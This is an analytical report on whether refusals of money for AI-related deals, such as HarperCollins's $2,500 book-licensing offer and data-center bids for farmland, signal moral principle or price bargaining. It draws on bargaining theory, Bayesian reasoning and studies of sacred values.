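# What refusing payment shows about an objection to AI, and when economic claims are presented as moral ones

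## Why a refused payment is taken as a sign of principle

People and organizations that object to an AI project are often offered money to accept it. This report calls them objectors and calls whoever makes the offer the payer. AI companies pay authors for the right to train models on their books, data-center developers pay landowners for sites, and large customers offer contracts to AI companies that agree to drop limits on how customers may use their models. Some objectors turn the money down. Onlookers commonly read a refusal as proof that the objection was moral, but an objector may also refuse because they want more money, the price was too low, or they distrust the payer.

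In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins asked some authors for permission to license selected older titles to a technology company for training an AI model. It offered them $2,500 per book for a three-year license. Daniel Kibblesmith, a television writer who also wrote the picture book *Santa's Husband*, posted his offer online, called it "abominable" and refused (The A.V. Club, *HarperCollins is asking authors to sell their books to the A.I. woodchipper*). When someone asked him a few days later what offer he would consider, he replied, "I'd probably do it for a billion dollars" (Roth, 2024, *Microsoft is the mystery AI company licensing HarperCollins books, says Bloomberg*). He added that he would want enough money never to have to work again, "since that's the end goal of this technology."

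Kibblesmith's two remarks suggest different objections. Calling the deal abominable suggests that he thought it was wrong, while naming a price, however large, suggests that he thought the offer was too small. A billion dollars may be a joke, a way of saying never, but the reason he gave for the figure supports a much lower one. Full-time authors earn a median of $20,000 a year, according to Authors Guild figures in The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*, and at that rate thirty years of lost work comes to $600,000. Kibblesmith presumably earns more than the median, though hardly a thousand times more. An observer therefore cannot tell whether he wanted enough to replace his livelihood or meant to name a price that nobody would ever pay.

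### Four explanations for one refusal

People commonly reason that someone who cared only about money would have taken the payment, so Kibblesmith, who refused it, must care about something else, and that this must be a moral objection. Bernoff accepted the same offer for a 2016 book on writing, and his *Why I took the $2,500 check to license my book for AI* closes by asking readers whether they would license their own books or are "morally opposed to the whole regime," with no third option.

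Treating a refusal of HarperCollins's $2,500 offer as a sign of principle assumes that the money was worth more to the author than what the author would have given up by accepting. The Daily Dot's *‘This is a land grab’* reports that David Wolman and Julian Smith, who wrote *Aloha Rodeo* together, declined the offer. Wolman was glad that the publisher had asked at all, but questioned whether $2,500 was fair pay for helping to build AI technology. They seem to have refused because the price was too low.

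The inference also assumes that the author treats the offer as the last one. Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, told Publishers Weekly that it was "very, very early in the game" and that AI might bring authors better business later. An author who would accept $2,500 if nothing better were available, but declines it to get more, is a holdout. The email to authors ruled out individual negotiation, so a holdout could only hope for a later offer or another payer.

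An author who finds AI training acceptable and thinks $2,500 is enough can still refuse because they distrust the payer or don't know who it is. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins US signs contract with tech company* quotes the email's explanation that HarperCollins had to keep the AI company's identity confidential. Bloomberg soon reported that the company was Microsoft, which declined to comment. Gottlieb said that most of his authors were uneasy with the terms, and that not knowing whom they were dealing with was one of their main concerns.

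That leaves principle. A refusal is principled if no increase in the payment would change it, because the objector thinks the act is wrong or not for sale. If Kibblesmith meant his billion literally, his refusal does not meet this strict definition.

A single person can hold all of these explanations at once. Literary Hub's *HarperCollins is selling their authors’ work to AI tech*, an angry commentary on the offer, describes the fee as insultingly small, which implies that a larger one would be better. It then urges authors to tell their publishers that their work will never be available for training, which would rule out a fee of any size. Kibblesmith's statement to The A.V. Club also mixes principle with economics. He predicted that the market would divide into readers who want to connect with other humans and readers content with machine-made text on demand, and said that those now selling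 were "chasing short money." That is partly a view about what books are for, but it is also a commercial forecast, and a writer who believed it would have a business reason to decline.

When an author has several reasons for refusing, it may be a mistake to ask for the real one. If she distrusts the payer and also finds the price too low, and either reason alone would make her refuse, then she would change her answer only if the company were named and the fee were also doubled. It is more useful to ask which changes to the offer, if any, would have led her to accept.

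### The terms of the bargain

Terms from bargaining theory make that question more exact. Suppose an author expects that having her book in a training set would cost her $3,000, partly in sales lost to machine-written substitutes and partly in plain dislike of the idea, and that the AI company would gain $7,000 from using it. If her refusal keeps the book out, $3,000 is her reservation price, the lowest payment she would accept if she couldn't get more. The most the company would pay is $7,000. Any payment between the two figures leaves both sides better off, and the $4,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. Economists call the money a side payment when the party that gains from a decision pays the party that loses in order to get its agreement.

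If the company offers $2,500, she refuses because the price is too low. If it offers $4,000, she might refuse because she hopes to get $6,000. The two refusals look the same to an observer, and both are about money.

Her reservation price depends in turn on her outside option, which is what she has if there is no agreement. The example has so far assumed that refusing protects the book, but this is often untrue. The journalist Alice Robb, who had a week to decide on the HarperCollins offer, accepted it without being sure she was right. The Decoder reports that she said AI companies had already trained on her book without permission. AI companies can also legally buy used copies of books, scan them and pulp the paper, a practice that a federal judge has held lawful, according to Author Media's *For Week Ending July 24, 2026* (2026).

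If the company in the example can do this, the author bears her $3,000 loss whether she signs or not. Any payment then leaves her financially better off than none, so her reservation price falls to about zero. The most the company will pay also falls, to roughly the cost of the used copy and the scanning, unless it will pay extra to avoid a lawsuit. An author who turns down $2,500 in that position cannot be doing it to avoid the loss. She may be hoping for more, distrust the company, or object to giving her consent.

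### What a "fair offer" could mean

Objectors often say they refused because the offer was unfair, which sounds like a moral reason. Whether it is one depends on what they mean by "fair". The word has at least three common meanings, which lead to different payment amounts.

The oldest standard is market value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) traces it to Thomas Aquinas and John Locke, who both took the just price to be roughly the going rate. In Locke's example, a merchant may sell an anchor for the usual 100 pounds, but wrongs the captain of a ship in distress by charging him 5,000. HarperCollins could defend its fee by this standard, since several hundred authors had already agreed to it, according to the email to authors. But there was hardly a market to consult. The economist Emily Oster, quoted in The Decoder, argued that Microsoft was trying to establish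 $5,000 per book (the author's half plus the publisher's) as the value of training rights. She argued that it had approached authors whose older books no longer earned royalties because those authors were likely to say yes. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer has proposed a stricter standard, the price a good would fetch in a competitive market free of undue pressure and unequal information. An offer from an unnamed buyer, with a week to answer and no room to negotiate, does not obviously meet it. But pressure and ignorance do not always make a price unfair, as the encyclopedia points out. A person who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich without being wronged.

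Full compensation, a different standard, is the sum that would leave the objector as well off as if the payer had never used the book. In the example this is $3,000, even when the company can scan a used copy and the author's reservation price drops to zero. An author can therefore be right that an offer fails to compensate her and still be better off taking it. Kibblesmith's remark about never having to work again appeals to this standard. Authors also stand to lose very different amounts, so no flat fee can match every author's loss. This variation is one reason to survey authors about their asking prices.

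Then there is an equal share of the gain. With limits of $3,000 and $7,000, an equal split means a payment of $5,000, which leaves each side $2,000 ahead. The mathematician John Nash arrived at the same figure by another route. His solution to the bargaining problem picks the payment *p* that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, here (*p* − 3,000) × (7,000 − *p*). At $4,000 the product is 3 million and at $5,000 it reaches its peak of 4 million. (The Nash solution is an equal split only when an extra dollar matters as much to one side as to the other at every point.)

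Equal shares have well-known problems as a test of fairness. The rule takes each side's outside option as given, however it came about. If the company can obtain and scan a used copy for $50, any deal must fall between zero and $50, and the "fair" payment drops from $5,000 to $25. The encyclopedia adds the case of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. A hiker who values survival at $1 million receives 99.9 percent of the surplus, yet most people would say that the seller took advantage of the hiker.

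For the author in the example, then, $2,500 may be a fair market price but too little to count as either compensation or an equal share. A complaint about fairness may also be about the publisher rather than the AI company. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* supports paid licensing but objects to splitting the $5,000 equally between author and publisher. The Guild holds that most of the money belongs to the author. Bernoff considered the even split normal because publishers and authors divide income from foreign translations the same way.

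### Price and dignity

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether some things should have no price at all. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that a man's worth is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power, so the buyer sets it, however highly the seller rates himself. Hobbes also thought that valuing a man below his own estimate dishonors him, and that small gifts are insulting because they resemble alms. A Hobbesian can therefore deeply resent an offer of $2,500, but a large enough offer would remove the insult.

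In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished price from dignity, which Hobbes had not done. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and has dignity if nothing can. Kant reserved dignity for morality and for human beings insofar as they are capable of it. The idea that refusing money reveals a principle comes from this distinction, but the distinction supports authors less than one might expect. Kant assigned a market price to skill and diligence in work, and an "affective price," based on taste, to wit and lively imagination. On this account, a book is something a person may sell. An author who appeals to dignity needs to say that the sale would degrade a person or breach a duty, and the value of the writing alone does not establish this.

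The two views can also produce the same behavior. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers* (Athanasiou, London and Zollman, 2015) describes a plumber who normally charges $50 an hour but has no work that day and would privately settle for $25. A wealthy neighbor, who knows that the plumber is free and dislikes being idle, offers him $6. The plumber doesn't object to the work, and $6 is more than he would otherwise earn that day, but if he has a Kantian sense of his own worth, he may refuse because accepting would mean going along with disrespect. His reason is moral, yet an offer of $25 would have removed it. By the strict definition, his refusal is therefore not principled and counts as a refusal of an inadequate price. The paper also finds that in repeated dealings a Hobbesian does best to act like a Kantian, which gives people who want only money a motive to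 speak of dignity.

### Why the reason matters

The reason for a refusal determines what could end the dispute. When the two sides differ over interests, meaning who gains or loses and by how much, some payment will usually settle it, provided the payer gains more than the objector loses. A dispute over principle calls for a change in what the AI does or in who decides about it.

The HarperCollins contract contained some terms of this second kind. According to Bernoff, the AI company agreed to prevent its model from reproducing more than 200 consecutive words of a book in one output, or more than 5 percent of the text in a session. Those limits address the fear that the model will give the book away, but not an objection to machines writing books, and the company may keep using the trained model after the three-year term ends. Each author could decide whether to accept the deal, which the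 Authors Guild welcomed. Giada Pistilli, head of ethics at the AI platform Hugging Face, regretted that such deals leave authors little room to negotiate and called for a broader conversation that included more of the people affected, as Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company amid rising copyright tensions* (2024) reports.

A payer who mistakes a complaint about price for a matter of principle walks away from a deal that both sides would have accepted. Lawmakers who make the same mistake may prohibit a use that better pay would have made acceptable to most of the people concerned. A payer who mistakes a principled objection for a complaint about price keeps raising an offer that will be refused at any price. Distrust calls for a different remedy. For those of Gottlieb's authors who worried mainly about the buyer's anonymity, naming the company might have improved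 the offer most.

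## How far a refusal should change an observer's belief

An observer usually can't repeat an offer with a higher price or a named buyer to see whether the answer changes. The observer knows only that someone refused, and has to judge how much more likely this makes a moral objection. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives the new probability as the share of all objectors who have a moral objection and refuse, divided by the share who refuse for any reason.

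A refusal is weak evidence of principle if most people without a principled objection would also have refused the same offer. This is true even though a principled objector would almost certainly refuse, and however sincere the person who refused was.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a payer makes the same offer to 1,000 objectors. Of these, 200 are principled, 300 are holdouts, 100 distrust the payer, and 400 are price-sensitive, meaning they will take any payment above their reservation price. The offer is modest, leaves room for haggling and comes directly from the company. Ninety-five percent of the principled objectors refuse it, as do 60 percent of the holdouts, 80 percent of the distrustful and 50 percent of the price-sensitive.

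In total, 190 + 180 + 200 + 80 = 650 people refuse, and 190 of them, or 29 percent, are principled objectors. The chance that a given person was principled was 20 percent before the offer, so a refusal raises it by only nine points. Someone who refuses is slightly more likely (31 percent) to have found the price too low.

Suppose the payer had instead opened with a generous and final offer, paid through a third party that the objectors trust. Principled objectors still refuse 95 percent of the time, but the refusal rates for the other groups fall to 10, 10 and 20 percent. That gives 190 + 30 + 40 + 20 = 280 refusals, 68 percent of them from principled objectors. The observer learns more from a refusal of this better offer only because more of the other people accept it.

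The table changes one feature of the modest offer at a time.

| Offer | Holdouts who refuse | Price-sensitive who refuse | Distrustful who refuse | All who refuse | Chance that a refuser is principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, open, direct from company | 60% | 50% | 80% | 65% | 29% |
| Generous only | 60% | 10% | 80% | 49% | 39% |
| Final only | 10% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| Trusted third party only | 60% | 50% | 20% | 59% | 32% |
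| All three changes | 10% | 10% | 20% | 28% | 68% |

No single change raises the chance that a refusal is principled above 39 percent, because the groups it doesn't affect still refuse. The table may also overstate how much a single change would help in real bargaining. A generous opening offer could persuade holdouts that the payer can pay much more, and then more of them would refuse.

The effect of a refusal also depends on the share of objectors who are principled to begin with. If that share were only 5 percent and the others kept their proportions, refusing the best offer in the table would raise the chance that an objector is principled to just 31 percent. Nobody has measured these shares for authors or landowners, so two reasonable observers can draw quite different conclusions from the same refusal.

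Bargaining experiments give some reason to expect that people who refuse money have different motives. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) sorted players into three types, two of which reject offers. The paper's model predicts that, when free to divide money as they like, players of one rejecting type would give away nearly 40 percent and players of the other would give nothing. Both rejecting types are spiteful to some degree. Players of the third type don't punish low offers, and they care only about their own payoff and about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Rejecting money in this game is therefore a poor guide to moral reasoning.

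People also misjudge evidence when they know exactly how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of varying reliability about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People read too much into clues that were right less than 60 percent of the time and too little into clues that were right more than two-thirds of the time, with the change occurring at about 64 percent. A refusal of the modest offer is as strong as a clue that is right 62 percent of the time, so people should interpret it about correctly. A refusal of the better offer is as strong as a clue that is right 89 percent of the time. If the paper's estimates carried over from its abstract task, a typical observer who saw that refusal would raise their belief to only about 54 percent, instead of the 68 percent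 the evidence supports.

This bias therefore doesn't explain why people treat ordinary refusals as proof. A more likely explanation is that people who see a refusal, unlike the participants in the experiment, don't know how reliable it is as evidence. To judge that, they would have to guess how many unprincipled people would also have refused, and they may not think to do so.

### When a refusal is a costly signal

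Whether an offer separates objectors depends on what each of them would give up by refusing. The general condition comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), a paper about hiring. Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. Spence argued that education can distinguish applicants only if getting it is less of a burden for productive people, counting effort and time as well as money. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would get the same amount of education.

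In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2 units, the extra pay of 1 is worth the cost only to the more productive workers, so education sorts the two groups perfectly.

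Refusing money can distinguish principled objectors from others in the same way, provided that refusing is a greater sacrifice for the others. Suppose an author would lose $3,000 in sales if an AI company used her book, and being admired for standing firm is worth $2,000 to her. If she has no moral objection, she refuses only offers below $5,000. If she also has a moral objection that weighs on her as heavily as losing $20,000, she refuses anything below $25,000. Her response shows whether she has that objection only if the offer is between $5,000 and $25,000, so an observer can't tell from her refusal of HarperCollins's $2,500.

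A refusal can be evidence of a person's belief even if it doesn't hurt them. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested whether a signal has to hurt an honest sender to be reliable. In their experiment with 196 students in Hungary, some players had a hidden quality and some did not. Each sent a strong or a weak signal to a receiver, who decided whether to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints. Signals became much more reliable when the strong one cost an extra 1,500 forints for players without the quality but only 200 for players with it. They stayed highly reliable even when players with the quality earned money by sending the strong signal, because faking the quality still cost more than the prize was worth.

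An observer should ask how much an unprincipled person in the same position would have given up by refusing. An objector who feels only relief at saying no can therefore give evidence as good as that from someone who agonizes.

Ida Huddleston, an 82-year-old landowner near Maysville, Kentucky, refused far more than the market price for her land. According to *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (Gioino, 2026), an unnamed AI company offered her about $60,000 an acre for 71 acres and offered her daughter, Delsia Bare, $48,000 an acre for 463 more. Farmland in the county sells for roughly $6,000 an acre. Hardly anyone who cared only about their land's market value would refuse eight to ten times the going rate.

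Huddleston's refusal is strong evidence that something besides the price mattered to her, but much weaker evidence of what it was. Spence noted that a signal can distinguish people by one trait but not another. Huddleston has lived on the land since she was 16. She also calls the offer a scam, doubts the promised jobs and believes that what comes out of a data center will be poison. Love of home, distrust of the buyer and a moral objection to the project could each have led her to refuse.

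A large offer can even create distrust. Farm Policy News' *Farmers increasingly rejecting data center bids for land* (2026) describes another Kentucky farmer, Tim Grosser, who turned down $10 million for 250 acres and would have had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to learn more about the developer. Most people who were only holding out for a better price would accept an offer that large, but others may refuse because the secrecy makes them distrust the buyer.

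### Wealth, finality and publicity

How much a person sacrifices by refusing depends on what the money would mean to them. For an author earning $20,000 a year, $2,500 is six and a half weeks' income. For one earning $500,000, it is less than two days', and a mild dislike of AI or of paperwork could be enough to turn it down. The same refusal is therefore better evidence of principle when it comes from the poorer author. Huddleston told a local television station that she didn't need the company's money. If so, she sacrificed less than the size of the offer suggests, although the offer to her family was more than three times what its entire 1,200 acres would fetch at the going rate.

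An offer is final only if the objector believes nobody will improve on it, and a payer can promise only that it won't raise its own offer. Ma (2026) reports in *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* that the race to build data centers is pushing up land prices. A landowner in such a market may believe a developer who says "take it or leave it" and still wait for a better offer from another developer.

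When others are watching, people who don't hold a principle have a reason to act as if they did. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) had 697 people choose between taking money and triggering a €350 donation to tuberculosis treatment, enough to save one life on average. Some chose in private, while others knew they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee.

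When the experimenters made a single offer of €100, 58.8 percent of participants refused it in private and 62.5 percent in public, a difference that could easily be chance. Other participants answered for each price on a list from zero to €200, and the experimenters then drew one price at random. Among them, the share who refused €100 rose from 48.3 percent in private to 71.9 percent in public. If the private and public groups were otherwise alike, about a third of those who refused €100 in public would have accepted it in private.

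The paper's explanation for the larger effect is that people can easily state a high price when they may never have to act on it. Kibblesmith could name a billion dollars because nobody was about to offer him that much. His refusal of the $2,500 he was actually offered is better evidence, though he announced that publicly too.

A refusal that makes the national news may be weaker evidence of principle than the same refusal in a private letter, particularly when the refuser is rich and can easily forgo the money. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can change their behavior to look better. As the stakes of being judged rise, an observer learns more about that ability and less about how people would act unobserved. Adding new observers can also leave the existing ones less well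 informed.

### Why repeated refusals count for less than they seem to

Repeated refusals of the same offer add no evidence of principle if every objector's circumstances stay fixed. Suppose the payer in the worked example makes its modest offer three times. The 50 percent refusal rate among price-sensitive objectors means that half of them have reservation prices above the offer, and those people will refuse each time for the same reason. The chance of principle therefore stays at 29 percent after the second and third refusals. An observer who treated the three answers as independent would put it at 51 percent.

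An observer learns more from a later refusal the more the offer has changed. If someone refuses double the original offer, they are less likely to have wanted only slightly more money. The second refusal is weaker evidence that they aren't holding out for a higher offer, because they have just learned that refusing raises it.

A first refusal can also cause the next one. *Over My Dead Body* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2009) describes people as unsure of their own deepest values and judging what kind of person they are partly by what they have done. Someone who turns down money once and comes to see herself as a person who can't be bought would lose that self-image if she accepted later. She may therefore keep refusing a price she would have accepted if it had been offered first.

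Refusals by different people can also share a cause. A hundred people could refuse the HarperCollins offer largely because it didn't name the buyer.

### Mixed motives and a continuous reservation price

Sorting objectors into four types makes the arithmetic easy, but most people are probably a mixture. A more realistic model gives each objector a reservation price with two parts:

reservation price = material loss + moral cost

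An objector's material loss is the value of the income or property she expects to lose. Her moral cost is the amount of money that would just compensate her for doing something she thinks is wrong. If she trusts the offer and isn't holding out for a higher one, she refuses whenever the material loss and moral cost add up to more than the offer. An observer can therefore infer from her refusal that the total exceeds the offer, but not how much of it is moral cost.

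Suppose two authors refuse $2,500. One expects to lose $3,000 in sales and has no moral objection. The other expects to lose $500 in sales and would need another $2,500 to set aside a moral objection. Both have a reservation price of $3,000, so they will give the same answer to every cash offer. To tell them apart, a payer would have to change something other than the amount, for example by guaranteeing their sales.

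The larger the refused offer, the more it raises an observer's estimates of both the material loss and the moral cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each could be anything from zero to $10,000, with every combination equally likely. The best guess for each is $5,000. A refusal of $2,500 rules out only about 3 percent of the combinations and raises both guesses to about $5,130. A refusal of $15,000 leaves only an eighth of the combinations and raises both guesses to about $8,330.

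An observer who can estimate the material loss separately can learn much more from a refusal. Authors whose older books no longer earn royalties probably have few sales left to lose, so when one of them refuses $2,500, most of the reservation price must come from something other than lost sales.

The refusal of Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old Pennsylvania farmer, comes close to measuring how much he valued keeping his land in farming. Developers offered him $15.7 million for 261 acres. Ma reports that he instead sold the development rights for just under $2 million to a trust that will keep the land in farming. Raudabaugh gave up about $13.7 million, less whatever the protected land is still worth as a farm. Keeping the farms was worth at least that difference to him, and could have been worth far more. He said that he didn't want to see the farms destroyed, which would be as good a reason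 to refuse a warehouse as a data center.

In this model, a strictly principled objector is someone whose moral objection no payment could outweigh. No refusal can establish that, because a slightly higher offer might have succeeded. Bénabou and colleagues call people "observationally deontological" if they turn down every price on a list and so look like people who would not do the wrong thing at any price. Their model shows that people whose moral objections are only of ordinary strength will also refuse every price on the list if they care enough about how they look.

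### What acceptance shows

In the worked example, accepting money is much stronger evidence against principle than refusing it is for principle. Only 10 of the 350 people who accept the modest offer are principled, so an acceptance lowers the chance that a person is principled from 20 percent to 3. This result depends on the assumption that principled people almost never accept. If 30 percent of them took the money because they needed it, the chance would be 15 percent after an acceptance and only 23 percent after a refusal.

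People who need money more will accept less of it to act against the same conviction. Suppose two authors object equally strongly to AI training, but an extra dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer one. If the richer author would need $50,000 to outweigh the objection, the poorer one would need only $5,000. Only the poorer author would accept an offer of $10,000, and an observer who concluded that she cared less would be wrong. Raudabaugh acknowledged that other farm families can't pass up this kind of money.

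Fear can have the same effect. Bare, Huddleston's daughter, signed a contract to sell, but she and her mother soon pulled out. Gioino reports that Bare was worried about what would happen if the company invoked eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for compensation, and that she felt pressure from developers who wouldn't identify themselves. If she thought she might lose the land anyway, her signature showed only that she preferred a sale to a forced taking, not that the company had met her price.

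Gibson (2011), in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, argues that people who accept a material compromise can still hold the value at stake as ultimate, and gives two examples from outside AI. The Anangu, an Aboriginal people, regard the Australian rock Uluru as sacred. They regained ownership of it but leased it back to a government conservation agency for 99 years, on terms that let tourists climb it. Mayans in Mexico, who believed that felling their sacred forest would make stars fall from the sky, agreed to selective felling to keep as many stars in place as they could.

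The negotiation scholars Max Bazerman, Ann Tenbrunsel and Kimberly Wade-Benzoni used the Mayan case to illustrate what they call the "pseudosacred," an issue that people trade away when failing to reach agreement looks bad enough. Gibson replies that both groups had little power and chose the least bad outcome available, which would mean the Mayans still held their beliefs when they gave up trees.

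Gibson is right about these two cases, but the argument needs a limit. If no compromise ever counted against a claim that something is sacred, no behavior could test the claim, and anyone could make it without risk of being proved wrong. How much a compromise should count depends on what refusing would have achieved. The Mayans probably could not have saved the whole forest by holding out, so an observer can infer little from their agreement about how much they valued it. But if a financially comfortable author could keep her book out of a training set by refusing, and she takes the money, an observer can reasonably lower their estimate of how strong her moral objection is.

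The Kentucky landowners fall somewhere in between. Huddleston and Bare kept their land, but the company assembled more than 2,000 acres from neighbors who agreed to sell, and the data center would stand next to the family's farm. A neighbor who opposed the project but expected it to go ahead anyway could have sold without changing their mind about it.

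## Refusals that come from principle

People arrive at a principled refusal in different ways, and the way they got there determines what, if not money, might change their answer.

An author might think it wrong to train machines to replace writers. She would object to a colleague's licensing deal as much as to her own, and only a change in what the AI company does would satisfy her.

A landowner might say instead that the land isn't his to sell. *Pennsylvania Farmer Rejects $15 Million Offer* (Allred, 2026) quotes Jeff Swinehart, who runs a charity that protects farms from development, on an attitude he sees among local farmers: "While my name is on the deed, I don't necessarily own it." Someone who thinks this way may have nothing against data centers. He believes the land is there for the community, so he might accept the project if the community agreed to it.

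An illustrator might think neither of these things and still feel that taking the money would betray who she is. She applies this rule only to herself, so she can watch others take the money without thinking less of them.

It therefore helps to ask how an objector reacts when someone else takes the same deal. The author would condemn the deal, the landowner would ask who had agreed to it, and the illustrator might not mind.

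### Friendship and money

The illustrator's position is the hardest to explain, since she doesn't claim that the sale would harm anyone. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered an explanation in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. He argued that friendship and money are incommensurable, and that seeing them this way is part of being a friend. In Raz's view, a man who tries to work out what sum would make up for losing a friend lacks an attitude that friendship requires, so he isn't capable of having friends, whatever figure he arrives at.

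Raz also noticed that the form of an exchange matters. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to stay away from their spouse for a month, yet they would take a well-paid job that kept them away for just as long. By convention, only the direct offer puts a price on the spouse's company.

Ruth Chang replied in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001) that if friendship and money couldn't be compared, dropping a friend for a dollar would not be the worse choice, but almost everyone thinks it is. She argued that friendship is emphatically better than money, so a loyal friend can compare the two and refuse the money for that reason.

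Both philosophers expect a good friend to turn the money down, so a refusal doesn't show which of them is right. They differ over a friend who considers the offer before refusing. Raz would see a willingness to put a price on the friendship as disloyal in itself, while Chang would not. Chang seems right about the dollar, and her account is also more lenient toward objectors, who often have to discuss an offer with a family or an agent before they refuse it. Unlike Raz and Chang, the law professor Eric Posner has argued that such refusals are strategic.

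Raz's argument is also narrower than objectors might like, because it applies only where refusing to put a price on a relationship is part of having that relationship. A farmer's tie to land where his family has lived for decades may be like that, but an author's tie to an old software manual probably isn't.

### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Psychologists call a value protected, or sacred, if its holder says it must not be traded for money or other ordinary goods. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca proposed that such values come from rules about what a person may do, more than from concern about consequences. They expected people with protected values to care little about quantity and a great deal about their own part in a transaction, to become angry when someone proposes a trade, and to deny that any trade is necessary.

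An author with a protected value of this kind would object to licensing one chapter almost as much as to licensing ten books. She might also turn down a fee even when the company can use her book anyway, because she doesn't want to agree to its use.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political judgment, used the term "taboo trade-off" for the exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) describes one of his experiments. People who considered a market in human body parts were angrier than people who considered paying someone to clean a house. They also judged anyone who would allow the trade more harshly and were more willing to cut off contact with that person.

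In another experiment in the same paper, *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy and spending the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought less of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy. When the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock called this kind of choice, between two sacred values, a tragic trade-off.

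These reactions fit Raz's view of friendship, but they also give people a reason to refuse quickly and angrily, regardless of what they privately think. A quick or angry public refusal therefore doesn't prove that the value behind it is absolute.

### When more money increases opposition

An objector who becomes more hostile when offered more is probably not holding out for a better deal or refusing because the price is too low. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) looked for this reaction by surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the occupied territories, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

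Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise on the issue in question. Some said no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it. These "moral absolutists," as Ginges and colleagues called them, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees.

The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to read a basic peace deal, a third to read that deal with a material benefit added, and a third to read it with a symbolic concession by the other side added instead. The table shows one of the two experiments in each group.

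| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
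| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit made people who weren't absolutists less hostile to the deal, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. In a second experiment with settlers, the extra benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism, instead of cash, and absolutists reacted the same way.

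The symbolic concessions reduced hostility among absolutists, though they were designed to add nothing material. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would take in no refugees whether or not Palestinians gave up the claim. With the concession, the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support violence were a quarter of those under the basic deal. The odds of intense anger and disgust among the students fell by about half, as did the odds that refugees would report joy at news of a suicide attack. The concessions don't seem to have worked by making the deal look more reliable, since they didn't make participants more confident that it would be carried out.

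Ginges and colleagues classified participants by whether they said "no benefit is great enough", and that answer predicted whether a better offer would please or anger them. This is good evidence that some people who say it aren't bargaining. But the deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured feelings and support for violence, not whether anyone would have turned down a real payment. Most of the money would have gone to a government, and some of it would have come from the adversary. Some of the anger may have been at a payment that felt like a bribe.

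A value that money can't buy may still be open to negotiation. Ginges and colleagues quote a 2006 interview with Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, who said that if Israel apologized for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. A population can also be more flexible than its absolutists. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to value 256 possible deals, and both publics preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular ones would bring tangible improvements to daily life, such as freedom of movement.

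A data-center developer is likely to face a similar mix of people. If residents react as these participants did, a higher offer to the town would win over those who merely dislike the project and strengthen the opposition of those who regard the land as sacred. A developer who looked only at the average reaction could miss both effects.

### Paying people to sign away their beliefs

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) gave 43 adults 62 pairs of opposing statements and asked them to choose one from each pair. Some were trivial, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker," and others were grave, such as whether the participant would kill an innocent person. Participants learned only later that they could sell their choices for real money.

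To sell a statement, a participant named an asking price between $1 and $100 and then rolled two ten-sided dice. If the roll was higher than the price, the participant earned the amount rolled and had to sign a document that included the opposite statement. Because the dice set the payment, asking for more than one wanted could only lose a sale, so participants had no reason to inflate their prices. They could also decline to offer a statement for sale.

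Gregory Berns, who led the study, said in Emory University's *How your brain decides whether to 'sell out'* (2012) that the researchers treated any statement a participant declined to sell as sacred to that person. The researchers were more careful in the paper itself, where they allowed that declining could mean either that the value wasn't negotiable or that the money wasn't enough.

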